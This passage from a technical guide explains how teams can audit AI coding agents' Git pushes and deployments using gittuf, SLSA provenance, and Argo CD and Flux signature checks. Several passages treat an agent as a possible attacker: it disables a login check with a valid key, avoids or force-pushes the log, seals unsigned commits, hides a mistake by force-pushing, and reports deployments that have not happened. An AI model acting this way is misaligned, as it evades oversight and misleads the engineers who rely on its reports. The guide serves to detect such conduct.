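Because the approval names the ref, no one can use Maya's approval of a change to `test` to change `main`. It also includes the current commit hash, which prevents anyone from reusing an approval for `main` next month to return the branch to an old state. The approval identifies the result by its tree because a merge commit's hash depends on when someone creates the commit, so Maya can't know it in advance. If the agent changes 20 copies to 200 after she approves, the tree no longer matches and her approval doesn't count. On GitHub, this protection against later changes depends on a setting.

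### One push and one force-push

Suppose `main` is at A and the log has 11 entries. The agent pushes commit X to its own branch, setting `copies` to 200. The load test fails, so the agent amends the commit to set `copies` to 20, which creates commit B, and force-pushes the branch. Maya approves B, and Omar merges it with merge commit M.

| No. | Entry | Signer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | `agent/sale` points to X | Agent |
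| 13 | Annotation: skip entry 12, "load test failed" | Agent |
| 14 | `agent/sale` points to B | Agent |
| 15 | Approvals now include Maya's, for `main`, from A to the tree of M | Maya |
| 16 | `main` points to M | Omar |

Nobody can remove entry 12 from the log, so the agent adds an annotation, an entry that refers to earlier ones and can mark them as no longer valid. The branch shows only B, but the log still shows that the branch once pointed to X. The log would keep the same kind of record of a force-push to `main`, which would also need signatures from two engineers.

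To verify `main`, gittuf starts from an entry it has already checked and goes through the later ones in order. It checks each entry's signature against the policy that applied at that point, so a key that the team retired in August remains valid for entries made in July. If the rule requires a second person, gittuf looks for a matching approval and ignores any signature from the key that signed the entry, so Omar can't approve his own merge.

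Entry 12 of the log contains the hash of X as plain text, which doesn't make X reachable, so the forge may eventually delete the commit. An investigator could then prove that the branch had pointed to a commit with that hash, but not that the commit set `copies` to 200. A team that wants to keep the agent's abandoned work still needs a tag or an archive.

The dates are also no more reliable than those in any other commit. The log establishes the order of the pushes, but an investigator who needs the exact time should look in the forge's records.

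If the forge dropped entry 16, Omar's copy of the log would still have it and would no longer match the forge's. To avoid discovery, the forge would have to keep showing Omar one history and his colleagues another. It couldn't combine the two histories because it doesn't have Omar's or his colleagues' signing keys.

A server can also present a log that is genuine but out of date. Yelgundhalli and colleagues leave this attack out of their analysis because developers talk to one another and would soon notice missing work. That is reasonable for people, but a GitOps controller has no such contact with developers, and an agent in a new container has no earlier copy of the log for comparison. A team can reduce the risk by storing the hash of the latest entry elsewhere and having the controller check that the log it receives contains that entry.

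### Cost and adoption

Yelgundhalli and colleagues tested gittuf on the histories of Git itself and of Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many computers. Its data added between 0.70% and 3.62% to the size of the repositories. The average time to verify a push depended on the rules:

| Repository and rules | Time per push |
|---|---|
| Git, branch and tag rules | 0.0015 to 0.069 seconds |
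| Kubernetes, one branch rule | 0.022 to 0.095 seconds |
| Kubernetes, one branch rule and 30 file rules | 0.29 to 0.59 seconds |

Half a second is hardly noticeable, but the times add up over a long history. With file rules, checking 1,000 Kubernetes pushes took 413 seconds, or almost seven minutes. A deployment job that starts on an empty machine should therefore save its last verified entry somewhere safe, so that it doesn't have to recheck the whole history each time.

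The bigger drawback is probably that engineers have to change their habits. An ordinary Git push doesn't add an entry to the log, and GitHub's merge button doesn't add one by itself. If only some engineers use gittuf, an attacker can still move a branch unnoticed until the next gittuf user pushes to it. Torres-Arias and colleagues warn that this user may unwittingly vouch for whatever others have added since the last entry.

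A team should also check whether its version of gittuf automatically verifies new entries when it fetches them. The design called for this, but according to the design document, last updated in May 2025, the program did not yet do it. Making verification a required step before deployment avoids relying on each engineer to remember it.

gittuf has few known users. In their 2025 paper, Yelgundhalli and colleagues wrote that some projects at two open-source foundations used it, including gittuf itself, and that the financial data company Bloomberg was running a pilot. One of the foundations is the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* (2025) announced that gittuf had moved up to the second of these stages and had recently reached beta. A company that adopted it then would have been an early user, with little experience elsewhere to learn from.

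### An old policy that still passed

*gittuf's policy can be rolled back to prior valid versions* (GitHub, 2026), a security advisory from May, describes a flaw in how gittuf checked its policy. Suppose the web shop's first policy let the agent move `main` alone, and the engineers later changed the rule to require two people. Before version 0.14.0, anyone able to push to the log could add an entry that pointed back to the first policy. gittuf would accept the old policy because the owners had signed it, and the agent could again move `main` alone.

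The flaw closely resembles a branch rollback, since the old policy was genuine but out of date. But an attacker couldn't restore a policy that the current owners' keys would no longer approve, so replacing an owner could block a return to earlier versions. The advisory rates the flaw as moderate.

Version 0.14.0 of gittuf adds a number to the policy files that must rise by one whenever a file changes, so that an old copy can be recognised. Existing policies don't have this number, so installing the update isn't enough. Everyone who verifies the repository has to upgrade, and then someone with authority over the policy has to run `gittuf trust increment-version` or `gittuf policy increment-version`. Debian's *CVE-2026-44544* lists packages based on versions 0.9.0, 0.12.0 and 0.13.1 as vulnerable, so a team that installs gittuf from Debian should check which version it gets.

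A rollback leaves an entry in the log. To look for one, a team can run:

```
gittuf rsl log --ref refs/gittuf/policy
```

The output should contain one entry for each policy change the owners remember making. An entry that points to an older policy means someone has used the flaw.

### The PHP breach and an agent with a valid key

In 2021, two malicious commits appeared in the source code of the programming language PHP under the names of two of its maintainers. The attacker had compromised the server that hosted the repository, so the server's login checks and access rules didn't prevent the commits. Other contributors caught them because they didn't understand the changes. Yelgundhalli and colleagues point out that a project with fewer reviewers might have missed them.

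This is the kind of attack gittuf handles best. Someone who controls the server can move the branch but can't sign a log entry with a maintainer's key. The next person to run verification would find that the branch didn't match its last valid entry. The same check would have exposed the moved tags in the tj-actions attack if the component's users had run it.

The researchers reviewed seven past attacks, including this one, and concluded that gittuf would have protected against all of them. They analysed the attacks but did not replay them, and the protection depends on people using gittuf. A developer who fetched PHP's code with ordinary Git would have received the malicious commits without a warning.

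The attacker could also be the web shop's own agent, using a key that the policy accepts. If the policy lets the agent move `main` on its own, it can push a commit that switches off the login check, and every verification will pass. The log helps only afterwards, by giving the investigator an ordered list of the refs the agent moved. Once others have copies of the log, the agent can't remove entries unnoticed. If the agent pushes with ordinary Git to avoid making an entry, the branch no longer matches the log.

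Requiring two people for `main` prevents the agent from making the change alone, even if it can use Maya's everyday key, because it still needs Omar or Priya. But if the agent uses Maya's key, the log will show her as the signer of its entries. The agent therefore needs its own key for attribution, as it does with signed commits.

The file rules can miss an edit that is undone within the same push. When one key has signed all the commits in a push, the design compares only the files before and after. For example, if a rule forbids the agent to edit the file that contains the login check, the agent can still switch the check off in one commit and back on in a later one, and the push passes because the file ends up unchanged. This is adequate for protecting production, but an auditor who wants to know about the intermediate steps has to read the commits.

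The agent also needs permission to push to the log. The log is neither a branch nor a tag, so GitHub's branch and tag rulesets probably won't stop the agent from force-pushing it. The team would discover a force-push by comparing the log with other copies, which is a good reason to keep one where the agent can't write.

If someone steals the agent's key, the design document advises the team to remove the key from the policy, revert the harmful changes and mark the log entries for those changes as skipped. The entries remain in the log, so an investigator can later see both the attack and the repair.

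### Forge audit logs

A forge's own audit log has some advantages over gittuf. It works however people push, its timestamps come from the forge's clock, and it may include events unrelated to refs, such as logins and permission changes. But users have to trust whoever runs the forge. Yelgundhalli and colleagues note that some past security flaws in forges could have let an intruder edit the audit log to hide an attack.

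| Question | Forge's audit log | gittuf's log |
|---|---|---|
| Which events does it cover? | Varies, so check that it includes pushes with the old and new hashes | Moves of branches and tags, policy changes, approvals |
| How long does it last? | The forge or its administrator decides | As long as someone keeps a copy |
| Can the team export it? | Varies by forge, and possibly by plan | Yes, with Git |
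| Does it identify agents? | If the agent has its own account, or the forge adds a label | If the agent has its own key |
| Who could alter it unnoticed? | Whoever controls the forge | Nobody, once others have copies |

An ordinary clone leaves out gittuf's refs, so a backup has to include them explicitly. Public archives of source code can provide independent evidence of the log's contents only if they copy those refs too.

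A team can answer most of the questions about its forge by having the agent force-push a scratch branch and then looking for the event in the audit log. If the entry names Maya, the agent is using her credentials. If the entry is missing or lacks the old hash, the team needs another source, such as GitHub's push webhook. Exporting the entry the same day shows whether the team could keep it beyond the forge's retention period.

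For a company that uses GitHub and gives its agent limited rights, regularly copying these records to storage the agent can't write to is probably a better choice than gittuf. The company already trusts GitHub to host the code, and nobody has to change how they push. gittuf makes more sense for a company that runs its own forge, as Bloomberg does in its pilot, because that forge's log is less independent. It also suits projects that have to convince outsiders who can't see the audit log.

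### What SLSA requires of the source

SLSA is better known for its levels for building software, but version 1.2 added a separate track for source code, according to SLSA's *What's new*. Its four levels give auditors a way to state how much a branch's history can prove:

| Level | History | Evidence | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The code is under version control | A statement of the level reached | Not required |
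| 2 | The forge records every move of a branch and blocks force-pushes; release tags stay fixed | An attestation for each new revision, made at the time | Not required |
| 3 | As at level 2 | Also covers the organisation's own rules, such as required tests, which it must enforce continuously | Only if the organisation's rules require it |
| 4 | As at level 2 | As at level 3 | Two trusted people agree to the final version |

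From level 2, the forge has to record who moved a branch, when, and to which commit. gittuf's log contains similar information, and SLSA mentions gittuf as one way to manage keys and protect branches. But the attestations contain only what the forge recorded, so an auditor can check that the forge issued them but has to trust that they are accurate.

SLSA also leaves the format of the detailed attestations to each forge, so a company that changes forges may have two sets of evidence that are hard to compare. The summary statement, however, has a common format. It contains the commit's hash and the level reached, and it should list the branches that pointed to the commit when the forge issued the statement. This list gives an auditor some of the ref information that a signed commit lacks.

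The guarantees apply only from the day a team adopts them, and only to protected branches. If an administrator switches off a rule and someone pushes to `main` before it is back on, the team can claim continuous enforcement only from a later commit. There may be no forge attestations for the agent's own branch, where the agent tries out and discards changes.

The standard has no category for AI agents. It defines a trusted person as a human, so an agent's approval can't be one of the two required at level 4. It also defines a trusted robot, which is an automated program that the organisation has authorised for specific tasks. No single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An organisation may permanently exempt such a robot from a rule, including the review rule. The standard's examples are Dependabot and bots that move code between repositories.

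A general-purpose agent should go through the same review as a person, even if no single engineer can change the agent's program. A literal reading of the rule might exempt such an agent, but that would defeat the rule's purpose. Dependabot proposes a narrow range of changes, whereas Maya can ask an agent for almost anything, so an exemption would let her change production alone. The team should reserve exemptions for programs whose output one person can't steer.

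SLSA allows an organisation to delete history only to meet legal or privacy requirements. This would normally cover a commit containing customer records, but not a messy series of agent commits, and probably not a leaked password. The organisation has to document its process, and SLSA recommends that the forge require an administrator and a second trusted person for each removal. It also recommends logging that a removal took place. The organisation may keep this log private, so an outside auditor who finds a gap in the history should ask to see it.

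## Tracing a commit to the deployment it produced

Even a complete history of `main` shows only which changes a team accepted. To learn which of them reached customers, an investigator has to connect a commit to the program that ran. This has been easy so far in the web shop, because the agent edited a number in `service.yaml` and the GitOps controller applied the file. A change to the shop's own code involves an extra step, because the code has to be built before it can run.

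### From an agent's commit to a running program

The shop's code is in a second repository, `shop/app`. A build job packages the code as a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run, and uploads the image to a server called a registry. Kubernetes, the system that runs the shop, downloads the image and starts copies of it in units called pods. Each image has a digest, a hash that identifies its exact contents just as a commit hash identifies a commit.

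Suppose Maya asks Copilot to speed up the checkout page, and Omar merges the result. The change then passes through these steps:

| Step | What happens | Identifier that leads to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Source commit | Omar's merge puts Copilot's change on `main` in `shop/app` | Commit hash `5e1c…` |
| Build | CI run 9304 checks out `5e1c…` and builds an image | Run number and commit hash, both in the provenance |
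| Image | The job uploads the image to the registry | Digest `sha256:9b42…` |
| Provenance | The build platform signs a statement about the image | The same digest, next to the source commit's hash |
| Configuration commit | A commit to `shop/config` puts the digest in `service.yaml` | Commit hash `c70a…` |
| Sync | The controller fetches `c70a…` and applies its files | The digest in the applied file |
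| Running workload | Kubernetes starts the pods | The digest in each pod's status |

The weakest connection is between the source commit and the image. Nobody can work out a commit hash from an image's digest, and building the same commit twice can produce two different digests, for instance because the image contains the time of the build. The investigator therefore needs a statement from whoever ran the build.

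### Build provenance

Build provenance is an attestation that describes how a build platform produced a file or image. SLSA's source track covers how a commit got onto its branch, and its build track, which has three levels, covers what happened to the commit afterwards. Simplified, the provenance for the shop's image would contain:

```
subject:               shop image, sha256:9b42…
builder:               GitHub Actions, GitHub's own machine
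externalParameters:    workflow build.yml, branch main
resolvedDependencies:  shop/app at commit 5e1c…
invocationId:          run 9304
```

The external parameters are the choices that someone outside the platform made for this build. SLSA treats them as untrusted and requires whoever uses the image to verify them. For example, the agent might be able to start a build from its own branch, `agent/sale`. The platform would then produce accurate provenance for the image, with a valid signature and the right repository. Only a check that the branch is `main` would keep this unreviewed image out of production.

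An admission controller, a program that inspects each object before Kubernetes accepts it, can make this check. Argo CD's documentation recommends using one to verify Argo CD's own images before deploying them. A team can verify the images it builds the same way.

SLSA advises checking provenance even when the registry is configured so that only the build job can write to it, because such settings are almost impossible to get right and keep right. In the attack on Codecov, a company that makes a code-testing tool, someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file where customers would download it. Provenance would have shown that the file didn't come from the expected build. It would have been less reliable in the SolarWinds attack, where the intruders had compromised the build platform itself. Higher SLSA levels make provenance harder to forge in that situation.

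Provenance identifies a commit, not an agent, and it doesn't show that the code is good. It affects what runs only if someone checks it. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes Rossoctl, a Kubernetes program that checks provenance for "agent cards", the documents AI agents use to describe themselves to one another. Rossoctl extracts the source repository and commit, and it can block a card whose signature fails verification. But unsigned cards still pass, even in enforcement mode, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. A team that copies this approach should set a date for ending the exception, because someone who can replace a signed card may also be able to supply an unsigned one.

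### Back from a faulty workload to the session log

A week later, the checkout page starts charging some customers twice. The investigator begins with the pods, since their status shows what is actually running:

1. Read the image's digest from the pod's status, with `kubectl get pod (name) -o jsonpath='{.status.containerStatuses[*].imageID}'`.
2. Find the provenance for that digest and verify its signature. It leads to run 9304 and commit `5e1c…`.
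3. Do the same for the last image that worked properly, and list the commits between the two with `git log (good commit)..(bad commit)` in `shop/app`.
4. Look for agents' commits in the list, and follow the `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer in Copilot's commit to its session log.

The third step matters because an image contains every change up to the commit it was built from. If the team builds once a day, a new image could include work by Maya, Omar and three agents, and the provenance may list only the last commit. If a squash merge has dropped the session-log link from the commit, the investigator has to find the log through the pull request.

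To find out who put the image into production, the investigator searches `shop/config` for the commit that introduced the digest:

```
git log -S "sha256:9b42…" -- service.yaml
```

If the build job made that commit and signed it with gitsign, the certificate also identifies the source, because it includes `shop/app` and `5e1c…`.

Faults can also come from configuration. If the pods are crashing because an agent reduced their memory in `service.yaml`, the investigation should start with the configuration commit that the controller applied, rather than the commit the image was built from.

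### What Argo CD and Flux record

Flux divides its work between several programs. One checks the repository at a fixed interval and stores an archive of its files. In the example in Flux's *Git Repositories*, which checks every five minutes, the status includes:

```
Revision:          master@sha1:132f4e719209eb10b9485302f8593fc0e680f4fc
Digest:            sha256:95e386f421272710c4cedbbd8607dbba…
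Last Update Time:  2022-02-14T11:23:36Z
```

The revision gives the branch and the full commit hash, and the digest identifies the archive. This entry shows that Flux fetched the commit, but not that Flux applied it. A second program applies the files and records the commit in the `lastAppliedRevision` field of a Kustomization object. An investigator who reads only the first entry could blame an outage on a commit that never took effect.

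Argo CD keeps a list of deployments, with a commit hash and time for each, under `status.history` in the object that describes an application. The `status.sync.revision` field, which is easy to mistake for this list, contains the commit Argo CD last compared with the running system, whether or not it deployed that commit.

Neither controller keeps these records for long. Argo CD's list has ten entries by default, so in a repository where agents trigger twenty deployments a day, it covers about half a day. Flux's revision fields contain only the latest value. Kubernetes also stores events, which are short messages about each fetch and sync, but deletes them after an hour by default. All these records are stored in the cluster (the group of machines that Kubernetes manages), where an administrator can edit them, and they disappear if someone deletes the application.

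A team should therefore send each deployment notice to storage outside the cluster, with the application's name, the repository, the branch, the full hash and the time. Flux (2026) announced in February that its notifications can also appear as comments on pull requests. Reviewers can then see that a change has gone live, but an account with write access may be able to delete the comment, so it shouldn't be the only copy.

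### Refusing commits without an accepted signature

Both controllers can check a commit's signature before applying it. This protects production even if someone has weakened the branch rules on the forge.

For years, Argo CD checked the signature on only the latest commit on the branch. Red Hat pointed out that this could let through earlier unsigned commits, possibly malicious ones. If the agent pushed an unsigned commit to `main` and Maya then pushed a signed README correction, Argo CD would deploy both.

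Argo CD 3.5, released in August 2026, added an optional check of the whole history. Argo CD's *Git GnuPG signature verification* describes three modes. `none` checks nothing, `head` checks the commit or signed tag that the application points to, and `strict` also checks every ancestor. *Source Verification Policies*, the Argo CD proposal behind the feature, illustrates them with a history of six commits, A to F. Commits A to C are unsigned, D to F have accepted signatures, and a signed tag, `1.0`, points to C.

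| What the team tries to deploy | `none` | `head` | `strict` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit C | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Tag `1.0`, which points to C | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Commit F | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

`head` accepts the tag because it checks the tag's signature instead of the commit's. `strict` refuses everything because A, B and C are unsigned, and it would do the same in most real repositories. Signing the old commits would mean rewriting history and force-pushing, which the proposal rejects because teams would have to relax one security measure to gain another.

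Argo CD checks commit signatures backwards only as far as a seal commit. To create one, someone with an accepted key reviews the old commits and adds a signed commit, which can be empty, with an `Argocd-gpg-seal` trailer that gives the reason. An earlier design would have checked the commits since the last successful deployment, but one repository can supply many applications, each with a different last deployment. The seal is stored in the repository, so every copy of Argo CD stops at the same commit.

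An agent whose key is on the accepted list could probably seal unsigned commits as well as sign its own, because the documentation describes no separate list of people who may seal. The same applies if the list includes GitHub's key and GitHub signs commits whose messages the agent wrote. Before relying on `strict`, a team should test this in a copy of the repository and set up an alert for any new seal on a branch that the controller deploys.

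Argo CD accepts only GPG signatures, so it would reject commits that Maya signed with an SSH key or that a CI job signed with gitsign. When a check fails, Argo CD reports an error and the application stays at its current version. Argo CD also rejects deployments from local files, according to its *Overview*.

Argo CD doesn't verify a repository that matches no policy, and if several policies match, it uses only the first. The check also doesn't work for some groups of applications that Argo CD generates from a template. The setting for the check belongs in the AppProject, the object that holds the rules for a group of applications. InfoQ's *Argo CD 3.5 Tightens Supply Chain Security with Internal mTLS* (2026) instead describes a switch on each application, which doesn't match Argo CD's documentation. Deploying an unsigned commit to a test application quickly shows whether the check is working.

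Upgrading Argo CD doesn't turn on `strict` mode. According to Argo CD's *v3.4 to 3.5*, the old settings still work for now, with a warning, but they check only the latest commit. endoflife.date's *Argo CD* lists versions 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6 as supported, so a team can be running a maintained version that has no `strict` mode.

Flux can verify the signature on the latest commit, the tag, or both, but not on earlier commits. When it follows a branch, it normally downloads only the most recent commit, so it doesn't have the older signatures to check. It has long accepted GPG signatures, and version 2.9, released in June, added support for SSH signatures (Flux, 2026).

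| | Argo CD 3.5 and later | Flux 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted keys | GPG | GPG and SSH |
| Commits checked | The latest, or all of them back to the last seal | The latest only |
| Signed tags | Yes | Yes |
| Gitsign | No | No |

`strict` is clearly the better check for a team that already signs everything with GPG. A team with a mixture of keys would probably do better to check the latest commit in the controller and have the forge require signatures on the rest. Neither controller's signature check detects a rollback, so both will deploy an older signed commit if someone moves `main` back to it.

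### Where the chain breaks

In the table of identifiers, `service.yaml` names the image by its digest, but many teams use a tag instead, such as `shop:v7`. Like a Git tag, an image tag can be moved to a different target. If someone uploads another image as `v7`, new pods may run different code although nothing in `shop/config` has changed and the controller still reports commit `c70a…`. Pods that started before and after the upload can run different code at the same time. The digests in their status show which image each one runs, but only while the pods exist. Putting the digest in `service.yaml` avoids the problem.

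Automatic image updates hide who caused a deployment. Flux has a program that watches the registry and commits each new image to the configuration repository, a feature that Flux (2025) declared ready for general use in version 2.7. These commits carry whatever bot name the team has configured, so a month of changes by Maya, Omar and three agents could appear under `image-bot`. Flux can sign the commits, but the signature shows only that the updater made them. If the updater writes digests and not just tags, an auditor can still follow the digest to the provenance and from there to the source. Automatic updates also let anyone who can upload an image with a suitable tag deploy it without a review in `shop/config`, so the team should control uploads to the registry as strictly as merges to `main`.

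Flux normally reverses changes made directly to the cluster, but since version 2.9 a team can configure it to ignore chosen fields. Flux's example is the number of running copies of an application, which many teams let an autoscaler adjust to match traffic. If Flux ignores that field and the agent runs a command to raise the number from 20 to 40, the change stays until something else alters it. The Kubernetes audit log records the change if the team has turned the log on.

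Even then, a person's name may not appear in that log. Argo CD has an optional impersonation feature that makes it act through an account belonging to the project. Since version 3.5, this has covered actions taken through the web interface as well as deployments. If Maya deletes a pod through the interface with the feature on, Kubernetes would record the project's account, and an investigator would need Argo CD's own logs to find her name.

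Rendered manifests add another commit to the chain. Teams often write their configuration as templates and use a tool to generate the final files, called manifests. Argo CD's Source Hydrator commits these files separately, and InfoQ reports that since version 3.5 they can go into a different repository from the templates. The controller's record then contains the hash of the rendered commit, which the agent didn't make. Searching the template repository for that hash finds nothing, but this doesn't mean that anyone has removed a commit. Each rendered commit should record the hash of the template commit it came from, and teams should check that their tool does this.

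Flux (2025) describes a "Gitless" arrangement in which the controllers read their configuration from a registry, so the deployed revision may not be a Git commit. The configuration files may still come from Git, but the team needs provenance for them as well as for the program.

### A deployed commit that `main` no longer contains

A force-push can break the chain after the deployment. Suppose `main` in `shop/config` contains commits A, B and C, and the branch has no protection. The agent has permission to push there, and the following happens:

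| Time | `main` | Flux's record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent pushes D, which switches off the login check | C |
| 10:03 | D | Fetches and applies D |
| 10:20 | Someone force-pushes `main` back to C | D |
| 10:23 | C | Fetches and applies C |

At noon, a reader of `main` sees A, B and C. An auditor who saved the hash of C that morning finds it still in place, so the usual test for rewritten history passes. But if the team saves Flux's deployment notices, it has one from 10:03 with the hash of D. It can compare that hash with the branch in a full clone:

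```
git fetch origin
git merge-base --is-ancestor (hash of D) origin/main
```

The command returns 0 if D is in the history of `main`, and 1 if the clone has D but `main` doesn't contain it. A clone made at noon won't have D at all, so the command fails with a different error code. A script should raise an alert for any result other than 0, because if it treats this error as a technical fault, it will miss the case it should report.

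If the saved notice is genuine, it proves that the forge gave commit D to Flux as the latest state of `main` at 10:03. Since `main` no longer contains D, someone must have moved the branch to a history without it. Flux's record of the applied revision shows that D's configuration took effect in production. If a colleague finds an old copy of D, the team can check it against the hash.

The notice doesn't show who moved the branch or why. The agent could have been hiding its mistake, or Omar could have seen that the login check was off and restored it the quickest way. The forge's push log can identify the account, and the reason may be found by asking the person or reading the session log. The hash doesn't show what D changed either. The forge may still have the commit, so the first step is to request it by its hash and save it under a protected tag. Flux's archive of the files may also survive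 for a short time, but it doesn't include the commit's author or message.

Moving the branch back may also not have undone everything. Both controllers can remove objects that are no longer in the repository, but a team can leave this feature, called pruning, turned off. If D had also added a new service and pruning was off, the service could still be running at noon with no file on `main` that defines it.

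If the team had told Flux to deploy a particular commit without naming a branch, the record wouldn't show that `main` ever contained that commit. Naming both is safer because Flux then requires the commit to be in the branch's history. If a force-push later removes the commit from the branch, Flux's next fetch should fail, which is a useful warning.

To catch such cases automatically, a team can run the comparison on all its saved revisions after every deployment and once an hour. The job needs a full clone, since a shallow one would cause false alarms, and the agent shouldn't be able to change the job or the list of revisions. Each alert should include the missing hash, the time of deployment, the current tip of `main` and the forge's record of the push. Where branch rules block force-pushes, every alert deserves immediate attention. If a controller deploys a test system from the agent's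 own branch, alerts will be common because agents often rewrite commits to tidy their branches. A weekly review is probably enough in that case.

GitHub's push webhook can also report force-pushes within seconds. The comparison adds evidence that the missing commit was in production, but it can miss a commit that reaches `main` and disappears between two of Flux's checks. Flux won't have deployed such a commit, and the only place to find it is the forge's log.

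### Testing an agent's claim

Agents report their own results, and a message such as "I have deployed the fix" is only text. The same records can show whether it is true:

| The agent's claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| "I deployed commit B" | B is in the history of the revision that the controller applied |
| "I deployed the new checkout code" | The pods report a digest whose provenance leads to a source commit containing the change |
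| "I reverted commit B" | `service.yaml` in the applied revision has the old value, and so do the running pods |

To check the first claim, the team runs the ancestry command with the applied revision in place of `origin/main`. Finding B on `main` isn't enough, because the controller may have refused the commit for lack of a signature, or someone may have paused the controller.

The ancestry test would give the wrong answer for a revert, because B is an ancestor of the applied revision both before and after it. The team has to look at the contents instead:

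```
git show (applied revision):service.yaml
```

If the file has `copies: 2` but twenty copies are running, the deployment may have failed, or Flux may be configured to ignore that field. If the file still has `copies: 20`, the revert may exist only on the agent's own branch. The agent may also have correctly reported that production is back to two copies, but removed B from `main` by force-pushing instead of reverting the commit. In that case, the comparison with saved revisions still raises an alert.

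Most mismatches will probably come from timing. An agent that merges its change at 10:01 and immediately reports success is wrong until Flux's next check at 10:03. The agent can avoid this if it can read the controller's status and is instructed to wait for the right revision before reporting. The team should still repeat the check with a separate job, using credentials that the agent doesn't have.
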